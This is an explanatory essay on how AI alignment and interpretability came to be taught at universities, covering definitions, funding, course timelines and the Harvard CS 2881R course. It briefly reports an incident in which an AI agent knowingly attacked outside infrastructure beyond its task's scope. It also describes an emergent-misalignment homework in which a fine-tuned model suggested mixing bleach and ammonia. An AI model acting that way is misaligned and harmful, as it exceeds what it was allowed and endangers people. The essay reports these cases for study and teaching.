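# How AI alignment and interpretability came to be taught at universities, and what that changed

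## What alignment and interpretability are, and why they were first taught outside universities

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its designers or users intend. Interpretability is the study of how a trained model arrives at its outputs. Both belong to the wider field of AI safety. Before 2018, computer science degrees barely covered either, apart from a few experimental seminars. By 2026 many universities offered graduate courses in them, alongside student reading groups, coding bootcamps and mentored research fellowships. Most of the ideas on the reading lists had been developed outside universities, in small institutes, on web forums and inside companies.

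### The terms

The worry behind alignment is older than the word. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people should "be quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want (quoted in Großmann, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, 2026). Social media feeds are an everyday example. A company would like its users to be satisfied, but satisfaction is hard to measure, so engineers train the system to maximise "engagement" instead. In *Progress Report*, an account of his research centre's first four years, Russell (2020) blames such systems for a drift towards extremes. He asserts that harm more than he documents it, but even without it, the example shows that a system can do exactly what its engineers trained it to do and still fail to do what anyone wanted.

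A system can also go wrong when the intended limits are clear. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, into a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face. One AI agent wrote that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope of its task, but carried on because the task was otherwise impossible and other agents were doing the same. METR classed this as misalignment. Großmann is wary of the term in general, because if people decide what they "intended" only after seeing the damage, almost any bad outcome will count as misalignment. A usable definition therefore needs a target fixed in advance.

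AI safety covers more than alignment. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defines it as research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems. If a chatbot gives a user working instructions for making a dangerous chemical, that is a safety failure. Whether it is also an alignment failure depends on whose intentions count, because the chatbot did what the user intended but presumably not what its developer intended. Biased hiring software is also a safety problem under this definition, though the paper shows that researchers often reserve the term "AI safety" for catastrophic risks from future systems. Courses titled "AI safety" usually cover alignment, robustness, misuse and policy.

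Explainability and interpretability both address the difficulty that nobody wrote the rules by which a neural network decides, so nobody can simply read them. If a network labels a photograph "car", an explainability method, in the older academic sense, might shade the pixels that counted most towards the label, so that a user could check whether the network had relied on the vehicle or on the road beneath it. An interpretability researcher would study the computations between photograph and label, and might find one group of units that responds to wheels, another that responds to windows and a third that combines them. Mechanistic interpretability, a term whose scope researchers dispute, aims for this kind of part-by-part causal account. Safety researchers want this more detailed account because a model's behaviour alone may not reveal, for instance, that it is deceiving its users.

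### The ethics that departments already taught

Computing students were already being taught some ethics. In the United States, the Accreditation Board for Engineering and Technology requires accredited computer science departments to ensure that students understand professional, ethical, legal, security and social issues, but lets the departments decide how. Some run a separate course, while others follow Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme, in which philosophers and computer scientists design short sessions for existing technical courses. Coverage is patchy. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (Dougherty, 2026) cites one review in which 33% of 250 programmes required a standalone computing-ethics course, and another in which 55% of 100 US bachelor's programmes required ethics teaching in any form.

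*More Than “If Time Allows”* (Garrett, Beard and Fiesler, 2020) examined the syllabi of 31 standalone AI ethics courses at 22 US universities. Bias appeared in 87% of them, automation and robots in 71%, and law and policy in 55%. Only 26% covered the "future of AI", a category that included both superintelligence and the future of jobs. Many of the syllabi came from a public list that instructors had contributed to, so the percentages describe this sample and not US teaching as a whole. Still, a student of that period who encountered the idea of an uncontrollable machine probably encountered it as a discussion topic rather than a technical problem.

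Ethics and alignment teachers would ask different questions about a social media feed. Garrett and colleagues found recommender systems and filter bubbles under "consequences of algorithms", a category present in 45% of the syllabi. An ethics teacher would ask how the feed affects democracy and who is harmed. An alignment teacher would ask how to specify a better objective than engagement, or learn one from people's behaviour. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, find the same split among researchers. Safety researchers look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers look for a social system that reproduces old inequities. In their network of authors, drawn from 6,442 conference papers published between 2020 and 2025, 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same camp. They sorted the papers partly by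 keyword, which may make the camps look more distinct than they are, but the gap is large.

### Why alignment grew up elsewhere

Around 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives the institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", a phrase I. J. Good had used in 1965 for machines repeatedly making themselves smarter. Discussion gathered on LessWrong, a web forum, and later on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Early academic interest came from philosophy. In 2003, Nick Bostrom at Oxford popularised the thought experiment of a machine that pursues the making of paperclips at the expense of everything else.

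*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how the community grew through web forums, career advising, forecasting, research and prize competitions. Together these recruited people, gave them something to read, published their work and rewarded the best of it, which is much of what a university department does for its students.

Computer scientists had considered the question but mostly set it aside. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) describes a panel of leading researchers convened in 2008 by the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the discipline's scholarly society. Selman, who co-chaired the panel, later recalled in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* that its members thought developments deserved careful study but no urgent action. They found the warnings, which came from outside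 AI, too alarmist. Five years later, by his account, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, chiefly because machine perception had started to work.

Many departments were slower to take up the subject. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares the reaction to the suspicion people feel towards somebody "trying to recruit you to their religion".

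Funding also helped keep the field outside universities. US federal agencies showed little interest in alignment research, so organisations turned to private donors, many of them tied to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where a given effort does the most good. In the early 2010s companies such as DeepMind could offer research time, resources and prestige that universities could not match. Reputation and funding seem to have mattered more at the start than academics' lack of hardware, which people often cite as another reason. Transformer also points out that less than a decade ago a handful of specialised chips was enough to train a language model. Lack of hardware and of access to companies' models seems to have become a serious obstacle later, and by 2025 training a frontier model took more than 100,000 such chips.

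Alignment researchers also did little to make their work easy to teach. Krueger asked those outside academia why they did not publish in the usual machine-learning venues, and in 2023 he listed their typical answers: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write such papers, or they were too busy and nobody wanted to. Critics call this habit insular, and it meant that a professor's reading list would include many forum posts.

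Concern about AI risk became respectable before the vocabulary of alignment was widely known. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 33% had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only the name, and 58% were equally unfamiliar with scalable oversight (supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors). No one was that unfamiliar with machine-learning algorithms. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and they were probably more interested in the subject than those who didn't, so the real knowledge gap may well be wider.

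### Berkeley's foothold

The first large academic base was the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. In August 2016 the funder Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch it. Stuart Russell, co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks, led the center, and Selman, the former panel chair, was among the collaborators.

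In *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), Open Philanthropy justified funding the centre as field-building, meaning deliberate work to bring people into a research field. It reasoned that a centre would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps build careers on it, and that a well-funded home at a major university would establish the subject within machine learning. Open Philanthropy knew of no other funder likely to provide substantial support soon, and understood that Russell would not announce a centre like this without that support. It saw only a 50% chance that, two years later, the centre would both be spending $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation.

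By September 2020 CHAI had nine faculty investigators and roughly 25 PhD students. It aimed most of its papers at selective mainstream conferences because Russell did not want the work confined to a "relatively small and cloistered" safety community. He believed the papers had helped make AI safety respectable, though he was judging his own centre's work. The 2020 edition of his textbook may have reached more people. Almost 1,500 universities used the book, and the new edition described the risks of giving a machine a fixed objective, though a university could use the book without teaching that material. In 2021 the funder renewed its support, partly to expand student training, with a five-year grant of $11,955,246 listed by Good Ventures.

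### Four ways of teaching it

Teaching took four forms, only one of which needs a university's approval.

| Format | Who runs it | Who gets in | Usual length | What a student produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit course | A university department | Enrolled students, often at graduate level | One term | Graded work, often including a project |
| Reading group | Usually students | Anyone interested, sometimes after a short application | Weekly meetings for a term or less | Discussion, rarely anything written |
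| Bootcamp | A non-profit or student group | Applicants who can already program | Days to several weeks | Working code for a series of exercises |
| Research fellowship | Usually a non-profit | A small share of applicants | About three months, sometimes longer | A research project, often a paper or public post |

The fellowships are the hardest to get into. Two of the best known, MATS and SPAR, pair newcomers with mentors for a first research project, according to *Math for AI safety* (2026). Applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. A smaller programme in Cape Town accepted about one applicant in a hundred, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. The ten fellows worked for three months with mentors from Google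 DeepMind, the University of Toronto, MIT and elsewhere.

### What it would take to show an effect

A programme that admits one applicant in a hundred will have impressive alumni almost whatever it teaches. Evidence that teaching changed anything therefore has to meet several conditions, the easiest being that the teaching came before the change. Russell and his colleague Anca Dragan taught a graduate course on human-compatible AI in spring 2016, before the grant that launched CHAI, so the grant cannot explain the course. Jaime Fisac, later a professor at Princeton, attended, and Russell traces Fisac's interest in CHAI's work to the course. The order is right in this case, but Fisac was already a doctoral student at Berkeley and might have found his way to the subject anyway.

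Showing that fellowships lead people to work in AI safety requires a comparison group, and there is very little evidence of that kind. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers more than 600 people from nine fellowships and finds that around 80% still work in AI safety. That figure is preliminary, and it is higher because it includes current participants. More importantly, there is no matching figure for similar people who never held a fellowship. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of 17 programmes, found none that had published a comparison group, a follow-up of rejected applicants, a matched control or a randomised trial. The programmes that mentioned what would have happened without them had asked participants to estimate it themselves.

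Comparing admitted applicants with rejected ones can help show whether a programme worked, but a careless comparison misleads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programme admits 20 of its 100 applicants, and three years later 10 of the 20 work in the field. If the organisers had chosen the 20 at random, the other 80 would be much the same sort of people. About 40 of them should then be working in the field too if the programme had no effect. A count well below 40 would suggest that the programme had helped.

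Organisers do not draw names from a hat, though. Say they look for research experience and are good at spotting it. Each of the 20 would have had an even chance of entering the field unaided, and each of the 80 only one chance in ten. Then 10 of the 20 and about 8 of the 80 end up in the field. The organisers could truthfully report that their fellows were five times as likely to enter it as the people they turned away, and the programme would have changed nothing. The gap would be entirely a selection effect, a difference that comes from who got in. In general:

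*gap between admitted and rejected = counterfactual effect + selection effect*

The counterfactual effect is the difference between what the admitted did and what they would have done without the programme. Here the gap is 40 percentage points (50% against 10%), and all of it is the programme's effect. If 6 of the 20 admitted would have entered the field on their own, only 20 points would be the programme's effect, a gain of four people, and the other 20 would come from who was admitted. The records would be identical in both cases, with 10 of the 20 admitted and 8 of the 80 others entering the field.

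To tell these cases apart, organisers could hold a lottery among borderline applicants, or compare the people who just made the cut with those who just missed it. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* describes far more applicants than places, so there would be plenty of candidates for either method. But the groups would be small. Even with all 20 fellows, a 95% confidence interval around the 50% runs from about 27% to 73%, so organisers would need to pool several years. Some rejected applicants may also join another fellowship, so the comparison would partly measure one programme against its rivals. Others may get discouraged and leave the field, and then part of the gap would come from the rejection itself.

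University courses are even harder to judge, because most keep no list of the people they turned away. A waiting list for an oversubscribed course could provide a comparison group. Without one, the obvious comparison is with students from the years before the course existed, but far fewer people were interested in AI safety then.

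## Course catalogues and grant records: when courses appeared and who paid

A before-and-after comparison needs at least the date a course began. There seems to be no register of alignment courses, so the dates come from teachers' web pages, university listings and funders' records. A handful of courses began in 2018 or earlier, and many more have begun since autumn 2023.

### The courses of 2018

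Two years after Russell and Dragan's graduate course at Berkeley, computer science departments on both US coasts were teaching AI safety for credit. DeChant (2018), in *AI Safety, Ethics, and Policy*, told Columbia students to expect much more reading, writing and discussion than in most computer science classes. Students began with *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the risks of advanced AI, then covered privacy, unemployment and autonomous weapons, and reached research on making AI systems operate safely towards the end. Although students needed an advanced course in AI or a related subject to enrol, much of the syllabus would have suited the kind of ethics course that Garrett and colleagues analysed.

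At Stanford in the same term, Sadigh (2018) planned a different speaker for each week of *CS 521*, and students who wanted credit had to attend six of the eight talks. An engineering director from Lyft talked about self-driving cars, and a justice of California's Supreme Court talked about regulating artificial general intelligence (AI that can act competently across many domains). Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, talked about training AI for tasks that have no simple measure of success, the problem behind the social media example. The seminar covered preventing car crashes as well as alignment, so whether it counts as an early alignment course depends on how strictly one defines the term.

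Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's Berkeley course, "Safety and Control for Artificial General Intelligence", has the title closest to what researchers now mean by alignment. Its date is the hardest to establish, because Open Philanthropy gives no year when it lists the course among those it did not fund but would have been excited to fund.

Few courses can be firmly dated to the years between 2018 and 2023. Sadigh's seminar evidently continued after its first spring, because Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — AI Safety Seminar* (2020) records a $6,500 grant to support it in January 2020, almost two years after it began.

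### The wave from autumn 2023

Hazan's *Teaching* lists his advanced Princeton seminar on AI safety and alignment in autumn 2023. The subject reached at least one philosophy department that term. *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)* (2023) describes a class open to the whole university, for students who knew nothing about how AI works.

In winter 2024 Roger Grosse taught AI alignment at the University of Toronto. As far as he knew, it was only the fifth time that a major university had offered the subject as a regular course, and all but one of the other courses were less than six months old. Hazan's course fits that description, but on a generous count Berkeley, Columbia and Stanford had already offered at least four older courses between them. Grosse may not have known about some of these, or he may have excluded a speaker series and a course that was largely about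 ethics and policy. His estimate is good evidence that several courses began in late 2023, but weaker evidence of the exact number.

Other teachers also seem to have overlooked the early courses. Before teaching a course at Harvard, Boaz Barak asked for ideas on the LessWrong forum in *Call for suggestions*. People who replied mentioned similar courses at Princeton, Toronto and Stanford, and one in a philosophy department, but not the courses of 2018.

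The cluster began less than a year after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. ChatGPT is the most obvious possible explanation, but the timing only suggests a link, because course pages rarely record why a professor decided to teach something.

More courses followed the one at Toronto, and some were taught more than once. Max Lamparth taught CS120, an introduction to AI safety, at Stanford in autumn 2024 and again in autumn 2025, with many of the same lectures (Stanford University, 2024, 2025). Peter Henderson taught a course on the subject at Princeton in spring 2025, with half the marks given for a team project (Princeton University, *COS 598A*). *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes a seven-week course for 35 students at the Shibaura Institute of Technology in Tokyo in 2024.

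In autumn 2025, the University of California, San Diego, offered *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* (Wang, 2025), and Harvard offered *CS 2881R* (Barak, 2025). Rinberg, the head teaching assistant at Harvard, wrote *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course* partly to help other universities copy the course.

| Term | Where | Course | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2016 | UC Berkeley | Graduate course on human-compatible AI | Russell and Dragan |
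| Spring 2018 | Columbia | AI Safety, Ethics, and Policy | DeChant |
| Spring 2018 | Stanford | CS 521, Seminar on AI Safety | Sadigh |
| Autumn 2023 | Princeton | COS 597Q, AI Safety & Alignment | Hazan |
| Winter 2024 | Toronto | AI alignment | Grosse |
| 2024 | Shibaura, Tokyo | Seven-week graduate course | Tan and colleagues |
| Autumn 2024 and 2025 | Stanford | CS120, Introduction to AI Safety | Lamparth |
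| Spring 2025 | Princeton | COS 598A, AI Safety & Alignment | Henderson |
| Autumn 2025 | Harvard | CS 2881R, AI Safety | Barak |
| Autumn 2025 | UC San Diego | DSC 291, Safety in Generative AI | Wang |
| Autumn 2026 | Fields Institute, Toronto | Mathematics for AI Safety | Liokumovich |

The Fields Institute, a mathematics research centre in Toronto, runs the last course in the table, *Mathematics for AI Safety* (2026). Unlike the others, this graduate course is open to students from many universities, in person or over Zoom, so a department with nobody able to teach alignment can still send its students to a course. It takes up to 60 students. Those from the institute's sponsoring and affiliated universities attend free, and others pay 500 Canadian dollars. The University of Toronto gives the course its own code, MAT1510.

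The institute also points students to lecture notes from similar courses at Toronto, Cornell and Harvard. Grosse had few such notes to draw on in 2024. He warned his students that many of the founding ideas were scattered across the internet, and that most of the topics he planned to cover had never been taught in a course like his.

Some of these courses may be less permanent than their titles suggest. Harvard University's *2025 Fall Harvard FAS Course Evaluation* (2025) lists Barak's course as "Topics in Foundations of ML: AI Alignment and Safety". A professor can usually change the subject of a "topics" course from year to year without seeking approval again. This lets a new subject enter the catalogue quickly, but the subject can disappear just as quickly if the professor moves on.

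### Electives and requirements

Tan and colleagues call their course an elective, and the others look like electives too. Harvard selected students for its course partly on a qualifying assignment, which a department could hardly do for a required course. Students who choose a course in AI safety are probably interested in it already. A compulsory course would also reach students who had never thought about it.

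The best evidence on requirements covers US undergraduate programmes. Muzny, Ithier and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S*, searched the websites of 569 institutions that together produce 86% of the country's computer science graduates. By April 2026 they had found 73 AI majors, 89 minors and 118 concentrations (specialised tracks within another degree). Their count of majors rose from 62 to 73 in about three months.

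Requirements could be analysed for 66 majors and 87 minors, and the AI courses were sorted into 13 types. These include machine learning, robotics, computer vision and "Responsible/Ethical AI", but there is no type for alignment, interpretability or safety. An AI ethics course is compulsory in 25 of the majors (37.9%) and 21 of the minors (24.1%), while 92% of majors require a general AI course and 77% require one in machine learning.

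Required alignment courses are therefore rare at best, though some may exist. They could be classified under "Responsible/Ethical AI" or "Miscellaneous AI", and at least 14 majors require a course in the latter category. Muzny and colleagues also left out the requirements of concentrations, the most common kind of programme, and postponed a study of electives. They did not cover graduate degrees, to which most of the courses in the table above belong.

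Approval delays may explain part of the absence. Muzny and colleagues estimate that a new AI degree takes one to two years to get through a university's approval process, so faculty probably had only a few alignment courses to borrow from when they designed many of the majors that existed in early 2026. Ethics has had more time, and US accreditation rules also require it, but there is no similar rule for alignment.

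The main curriculum guidelines don't fill the gap. About once a decade, a task force convened by the Association for Computing Machinery recommends what a computer science degree should contain. The latest edition, CS2023, gives AI 12 of 270 core hours, up from none in the 2013 edition. Muzny and colleagues list the 12 units into which CS2023 divides AI, and no unit's name mentions alignment or interpretability. The closest is "applications and societal impact", one of five units that the task force wants every student to take. A teacher could easily cover alignment in that unit, but its name doesn't suggest that they must. At the usual pace, the next edition will appear around 2033.

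The guidelines may not matter much. They are recommendations, and Muzny and colleagues found no documented case of a university applying them to its whole curriculum. Professors could teach alignment whether or not CS2023 mentioned it, and a unit name would probably not have persuaded a reluctant department to make the subject compulsory.

### Alignment as one week of something else

A search by course title also misses alignment when it is taught as a week or an assignment within a general course. *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (2025) describes a three-credit undergraduate course, for students of any background, that grew out of a one-credit seminar in autumn 2023. Week 13 covers "AI Alignment and Existential Threats", after weeks on robotics, computer vision, bias and misinformation.

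The introductory AI course described in *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (2026) opens with alignment. Students play a browser game by Frank Lantz, log their milestones, and write two or three pages connecting the game to a concept. One option is the value-alignment problem together with specification gaming, where a system satisfies the wording of its objective but defeats its purpose. Another is whether a machine that perfectly carries out its goal can be evil, or whether the responsibility lies with its designers.

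Interpretability is also taught as part of broader courses. At Princeton, Arora includes it among the advanced topics of a general course on deep learning, alongside diffusion models and fine-tuning. Adding a week like this is easy for a department because the professor only has to change the schedule. The week may also reach students who would never sign up for a course on AI safety, though they get a few hours of the subject rather than a term.

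### Japan and India

Most of the courses with a clear date are in North America. This may be partly because universities there publish more, so surveys from elsewhere are especially useful.

Tan and colleagues compared their Tokyo course with nine other offerings and rated each for structured technical practice, such as attacking a model to find its weaknesses, analysing its internals or reproducing a published result.

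| Offering | Level | Technical practice |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford CS120 | Undergraduate | Yes |
| Princeton COS 597Q | Graduate and undergraduate | Limited |
| UC Berkeley, student-led introduction | Undergraduate | Yes |
| Carnegie Mellon 15-783, Trustworthy AI | Graduate | Yes |
| MIT, ethics for engineers | Undergraduate and professional | Limited |
| BlueDot Impact, non-degree courses | Open | Partial |
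| University of Tokyo, AI and Social Justice | Short intensive | Limited |
| University of Tsukuba, Human-Centered AI | Graduate electives | Limited or varies |
| Tokyo and Kyoto, workshops | Non-credit | Limited |

Tan and colleagues conclude that Japanese courses lean towards ethics and literacy and give students less practice in testing AI systems. That may well be right, but their ratings are weak evidence for it. They describe all six offerings outside Japan as at least partly technical, yet rate two of them "Limited". One is Hazan's Princeton seminar, in which, by their account, students did coding projects that replicated or extended technical safety papers. They call the selection illustrative, and they had designed their own course to fill the gap they describe. Nine hand-picked entries can show that technical courses exist outside Japan, but not how common such courses are there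 or in Japan.

The evidence from India is much larger, although it concerns AI ethics. Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi (2025), in *AI Ethics Education in India*, read 3,395 syllabi in computing and related subjects from institutions on the national list of the top 100 for engineering. Only 75 of them, or 2.21%, contained any substantial AI ethics, and 60% of those gave it a single session. Safety and robustness came up in 16% of the 75, or about 12 courses, which is roughly one in 280 of all the syllabi. That figure overstates the teaching of alignment, because the category includes ordinary reliability and secure behaviour as well as safe reinforcement learning. Value misalignment falls under a separate category, the problems of generative AI, which came up in about 11% of the 75.

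Fewer than half of the top 100 institutions had made their curricula or syllabi public on their own websites. Mittal and colleagues don't claim their sample is representative, and they suspect it contains too many teachers who are comfortable sharing their materials. If those teachers are also more interested in ethics, the true share is below the reported 2%. The figure could also be too low, because the search was for ethical content and could have missed a purely technical course on interpretability. But even if the true share were much higher than 2%, AI ethics, let alone alignment, would not be a normal part of an Indian computing degree.

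### What a course page leaves out

A course page rarely shows how many people wanted to take the course or how many did. At Harvard, 274 people filled in a form to express interest. Rinberg puts the class at about 70 students, and the university's evaluation lists a course audience of 65. Barak's course page includes none of these figures. The Fields Institute publishes a limit of 60, which doesn't show how many people enrolled. Stanford lets staff and students sit in on CS120 without registering and keeps no official record of them.

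The schedule on a course page is also a plan that may change. The last two speakers in Sadigh's 2018 seminar cancelled, and Barak's schedule for autumn 2025 still lists several experiments and readings as "to be determined". Such a page can show that a university offered a course in a certain term and roughly what the teacher intended, but not whether the teaching was good or whether the course changed anyone's plans.

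The timeline omits courses with no public page, and older courses are more likely to be missing because pages disappear as professors move and departments rebuild their websites. Teachers may also publicise their work more than they used to. Harvard's staff, for example, posted lectures and student papers online and encouraged students to write for LessWrong. Both effects make the growth since 2023 look steeper than it was. They are unlikely to account for all of it, because Grosse noticed the cluster at the time, when the pages of any recent course would still have been online.

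### What the course development grants paid for

Open Philanthropy, which funded Berkeley's centre, also paid academics to create courses, under a programme it has since closed for the foreseeable future. Eligible subjects included technical work on alignment, but applicants could also propose courses on the economics of advanced AI, engineered pandemics, effective altruism or longtermism, the view that people should give significant weight to the long-term effects of their actions.

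An academic in any country could apply for a grant by sending a one-page outline, a short reading list, a budget and a CV. Mid-career academics could expect roughly $30,000 to $50,000 if the grant covered a summer salary or a teaching buyout, which frees a professor from another class to prepare the new one. The money could also pay for graduate assistants and up to $10,000 for guest speakers. Universities could add no more than 10% for overheads.

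After the term ended, the professor had to send the funder the syllabus, enrolment figures, student evaluations and half a page on how the teaching had gone, plus the final exam or paper if the university allowed it. These reports would have given the funder information that catalogues lack, but its public list of 17 past grantees links to syllabi for 12 of them and includes no enrolment figures or evaluations. The funder also hoped that grantees would teach the course at least three times, though it didn't require this.

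Eight of the 17 entries on that list mention longtermism or effective altruism. Only three have alignment or interpretability in the title: Daniel Brown's "Human-AI Alignment", Federico Faroldi's "Law, Ethics, and AI: Alignment and Normative Risk" and Mike X Cohen's "Mechanistic Interpretability". Others touch on the subject, and one entry is a forecasting course taught partly by Jacob Steinhardt, but this was a small programme for spreading alignment courses.

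The individual sums were modest as well. Open Philanthropy's *University of Utah — Course on Human-AI Alignment* (2023) records $31,773 for Brown in August 2023. The funder also recommended $58,141 for Ben Levinstein at the University of Illinois to develop "Computation and Humanity's Future", which was to combine alignment with other topics from computer science and philosophy. It gave €22,000 (about $23,245) for Faroldi's course at the University of Pavia. The three grants total roughly $113,000, less than 1% of what Open Philanthropy committed when it renewed its support for Russell's centre in 2021.

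Open Philanthropy recommended a much larger grant to Princeton, of $500,000 over four years, for course development, teaching and research by two of Hazan's doctoral students, Jennifer Sun and Xinyi Chen, so that they could explore a move from optimisation algorithms to alignment. Most of the money presumably went on research and living costs, so the total doesn't indicate what a course cost. The grant does show that the funder saw teaching as one way to bring researchers into the field, including those doing the teaching.

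### How much influence the donor had

The funder placed the Illinois, Pavia and Princeton grants within its work on growing the community of people who focus on global catastrophic risks, so recruitment was part of the purpose. A donor that wants more people to enter a field has an interest in how professors teach it, and a sceptical colleague could reasonably ask whether a course paid for on those terms would treat the objections fairly.

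The grant conditions offer some reassurance, because the funder invited original approaches, including critical ones. It also treated the outline as provisional, so a professor could change the course considerably while preparing it. The main constraint was the topic. For alignment courses, the funder was interested in those that discussed the risks, "especially potential existential risks", and examined how technical research bears on them. A professor who thought such risks exaggerated could apply to teach a course arguing that, but one who thought the whole subject a distraction from, say, biased hiring software would have had a much harder time getting a grant. The funder therefore mostly influenced which questions got a course, and had much less influence over the answers. It is hard to tell from a list of titles whether any critics won a grant.

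The stronger reason to doubt that the donor shaped the field's teaching is that professors did much of it without these grants. The courses at Columbia, Toronto, Harvard and San Diego are not on the list of grantees. The donor also names eight courses that it didn't fund but would have been excited to, including Critch and Russell's at Berkeley and one on effective altruism by the philosopher Peter Singer.

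Some teachers without a course grant from Open Philanthropy still had ties to it. In a footnote to an earlier version of its list, Open Philanthropy noted that some of the teachers it hadn't funded worked for organisations it did fund. Russell's centre was one, and the footnote covers four of the seven courses then on that part of the list. Brown had a separate $140,000 grant for his alignment research at Utah. Christiano was advising Open Philanthropy on AI safety when he spoke at Stanford in 2018, well before it gave that seminar any money. If Open Philanthropy affected what students learned, it probably did so mainly by supporting researchers who went on to teach, and a list of course grants shows little of that support.

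The earlier programme had paid academics to design their own courses, so its grantees produced a varied collection. Later, in reply to Rinberg's account, a grantmaker at the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, invited faculty and graduate students at other research universities to register interest in running a version of the Harvard seminar. The organisation might be able to help with administrative costs. Helping universities copy one successful course is cheaper and faster, but it also spreads one professor's choices about what matters.

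Companies have become involved too. Thinking Machines, an AI company, gave Wang's students in San Diego access to its tool for fine-tuning models. According to the course page, the sponsorship does not influence grading or content. Barak works at OpenAI as well as Harvard. He disclosed this as a potential conflict of interest, told students whom to contact if it troubled them, and said he would consider it a success if they worked on safety anywhere, including at OpenAI's competitors.

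One reader of Rinberg's post still feared that courses so close to OpenAI would dismiss the dangers of self-improving AI, which the company has said it wants to develop. Barak's schedule included a full session on the subject, which partly answers the complaint, although the session may still have understated the dangers. Another reader worried less about Barak than about the people who never get to teach such a course, because computer science departments seldom hire those most alarmed by AI.

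## Reports from inside the courses

Course pages describe only what teachers planned, so the main sources for what happened in the classroom are teachers' own accounts and end-of-term student questionnaires. The fullest record is of Barak's CS 2881R at Harvard in autumn 2025. Rinberg, the head teaching assistant, wrote a long account of how the staff ran the course, and the staff published the students' official evaluation, including unflattering comments. Teachers of two very different courses, one at a Japanese engineering university and one in a philosophy department, have also written about their experience.

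### Getting into the Harvard course

In *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), Barak said he capped the class at about 70 students because a larger group would make discussion harder and he had limited computing resources. An interest form was filled in by 274 people. To apply, students at Harvard or MIT had to complete a "Homework Zero" by 4 August, a month before the first lecture. Even a good submission didn't guarantee a place, because the staff also considered applicants' interest and background.

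The homework was to replicate a version of a result called emergent misalignment. A model fine-tuned (trained further) on a narrow set of bad examples can start to behave badly on unrelated subjects. One model trained on subtly wrong arithmetic later suggested that a bored user try mixing bleach and ammonia, which produces a toxic gas. Applicants received code and instructions, and Barak offered to refund up to $40 of their computing costs.

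This was a sensible way to choose a class, but it makes the course's results harder to interpret, because anyone who spends part of the summer fine-tuning a model for a course that may turn them away is already keen. In *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction*, their write-up of the first lecture, the students Jay, Natalia and Atticus explain that one of them was helping to run Harvard's AI safety student group when he enrolled.

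The 274 forms are good evidence of demand at Harvard and MIT, although filling in a form takes minutes and Rinberg doesn't say how many people finished the homework. They are weaker evidence of demand at a university without a well-known teacher who also works at OpenAI.

### Two projects and a poster

For the midterm assignment, students reproduced a result from one of five papers that the staff suggested, then added a small variation of their own, such as changing the prompts or using a different model or dataset. Rinberg wanted work that was hard to do but easy to check. Reproducing a paper's main figure fit because a grader can see fairly quickly whether a group has succeeded.

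For the final project, most students formed groups of two to four and chose between a longer replication and an open-ended research question. Staff expected the open-ended groups to review the literature, think carefully about how to evaluate results and explain how the work might make AI safer. Two of these groups looked for ways to identify an unknown model from its answers to as few queries as possible. Each group had to write a one-page proposal and meet a teaching assistant about two weeks after receiving the assignment. The papers, five to ten pages in the style of a machine-learning conference, were due on 3 December, and students presented posters a week later.

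Nearly every week a group of volunteers also gave a 15-minute talk on a small experiment related to the lecture. Midway through the term, in *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, Barak listed these experiments among the things working well. Rinberg liked them too, but noticed that students put in a lot of work with little guidance and no credit. He suggested that future volunteers get extra credit or skip the midterm assignment.

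The computing was cheap. Barak reimbursed each group about $50 for the midterm and up to $500 for the final project, and most students used much less. If all 69 students had worked in pairs and spent the full allowance, the total would have been about $19,000, still less than the $30,000 to $50,000 that Open Philanthropy expected to pay a mid-career academic to develop a course.

Staff time is probably the bigger obstacle to copying the course. Most groups brought their final projects to Rinberg, whom they saw as the assistant most committed to AI safety, and he had to limit each meeting strictly to half an hour. One student complained that a single teaching fellow had devised the assignments while the other staff were much less involved. Another university could reuse the materials but would still need someone who knew the research well enough to advise perhaps 20 or 30 groups at once.

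### What the Harvard students said

Of the 65 students on Harvard University's list, 44 evaluated the course, but no more than 35 answered any one question. Students rated most parts of the course above the department's average on a five-point scale.

| Question | Answers | Course mean | Department mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course overall | 35 | 4.43 | 3.99 |
| Materials | 34 | 4.41 | 4.13 |
| Assignments | 32 | 4.19 | 3.79 |
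| Feedback on students' work | 32 | 3.59 | 3.68 |

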